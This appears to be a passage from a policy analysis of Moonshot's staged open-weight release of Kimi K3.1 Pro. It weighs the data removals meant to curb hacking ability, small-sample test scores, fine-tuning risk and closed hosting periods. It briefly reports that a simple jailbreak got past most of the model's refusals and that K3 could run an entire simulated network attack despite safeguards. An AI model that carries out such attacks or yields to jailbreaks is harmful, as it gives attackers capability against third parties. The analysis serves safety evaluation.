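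Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removals. The company's test covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of four models.

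| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier reasonably calls the effect modest and the remaining score high for a model that anyone can download.

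The test may also be too small to measure such a modest effect. All four percentages are possible with as few as 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. If Moonshot used 21 tasks, the removals lowered K3.1 Pro's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test also seems to be much easier than ExploitBench. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required running arbitrary code, but it never ran arbitrary code in the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

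AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot justified the release by saying it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is looser than one that compares a model with models people can already download. A developer could meet it by staying behind some closed model and still greatly increase what someone can do without a monitored service.

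K3.1 Pro might also pass the stricter comparison, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher on Moonshot's test. The version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removals would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model. The removals may therefore have affected the model's rank more than what an attacker could do with it. With 21 tasks, though, the released model would be only one task behind DeepSeek's.

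Moonshot's comparison also does not show how easily fine-tuning could restore the lost ability, because the company trained both versions itself. An attacker would instead fine-tune the published weights on security material, much of which is public, including practice puzzles and descriptions of old flaws. The same base model scored 90.5% when its training included such material, but Moonshot had far more computing power than most attackers do.

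Such training can fail, as it did with gpt-oss, but K3.1 Pro may have fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. The published model already solves 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so an attacker could raise its score by at most 19 points. A fine-tuning test on harder tasks, such as those in ExploitBench, would therefore be more informative than repeating this one.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, for FAR.AI, 2026) found that the model refused almost all direct harmful requests, but that a simple attack got past most of its refusals. This result is about refusals, so it doesn't answer the question about fine-tuning.

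The 12 days of hosting had no effect on the removals, because Moonshot had finished them, tested the result and announced both scores by the day the service opened. Outsiders could then try the filtered model, but they could not repeat the comparison without the unfiltered one.

### Short periods and fixed dates

A defender of closed periods could fairly object that 11 or 12 days is too short to test the idea. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that serious research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Suppose that hosted use would reveal some problem after 100 days on average, with the same chance each day (an invented figure). Then

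chance of seeing it within *t* days = 1 − *e*^(−*t* / 100)

The chance is about 10% in 11 days and 93% in nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release. Finding little in Moonshot's closed periods is therefore almost no evidence of what a much longer period would find. But the formula applies only to problems that hosted use can reveal.

A closed period may also end earlier than the developer planned. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, according to Solaiman.

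Moonshot announced both of its publication dates in advance. With advance notice, defenders know how long they have to prepare and customers can plan. But a company that has promised the weights by a certain day can't withhold them without publicly breaking its word, and a period of 11 days leaves hardly any time to investigate a warning. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot was prepared to cancel either release, or what would have persuaded it to.

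Comparing what people knew before and after a release is also an imperfect test, because more people study the model afterwards, and they have had more time and often better tools. Some of what they find would have come out anyway. A fairer comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same model, time and budget, but give one team hosted access and the other the weights. Che and colleagues came closer to this by using both prompts and tampering on the same models, though those models were much smaller than K3.

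### Whether hosted use changed a release

Developers change hosted products because of what users find, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is much harder to find a case where hosted use led a developer to cancel or change a weight release. Moonshot, for example, published both of its models on schedule.

Developers who have explained their release decisions, such as Wallace and colleagues for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines for Inkling, have mostly relied on tests.

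Tests also led OpenAI to slow one of its most capable models. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this followed internal evaluations. OpenAI had not said it would publish Astra's weights, so the case isn't a direct test of the argument. But it shows that a developer can find a reason to delay a model before the public has used it.

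Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from K3.1 Pro may be the closest to an exception. By October, the company had three months of experience with K3, and the British and American institutes had publicly criticised its safeguards. Either may have influenced the decision. But most of that experience came after K3's weights were public, and Moonshot referred to measurements made while training the new model when it explained the decision. The company may also have had political reasons to publicise the change. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

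Hosted use may sometimes affect these decisions even though there is no clear example. Developers rarely announce dropped plans, so a company that kept its weights private after seeing alarming abuse might leave no public record of the reason. Another possible explanation is that hosted use revealed nothing serious enough to stop most releases. That is less convincing for K3, because four days before the release, experts from two governments had publicly reported that it could carry out an entire simulated network attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.
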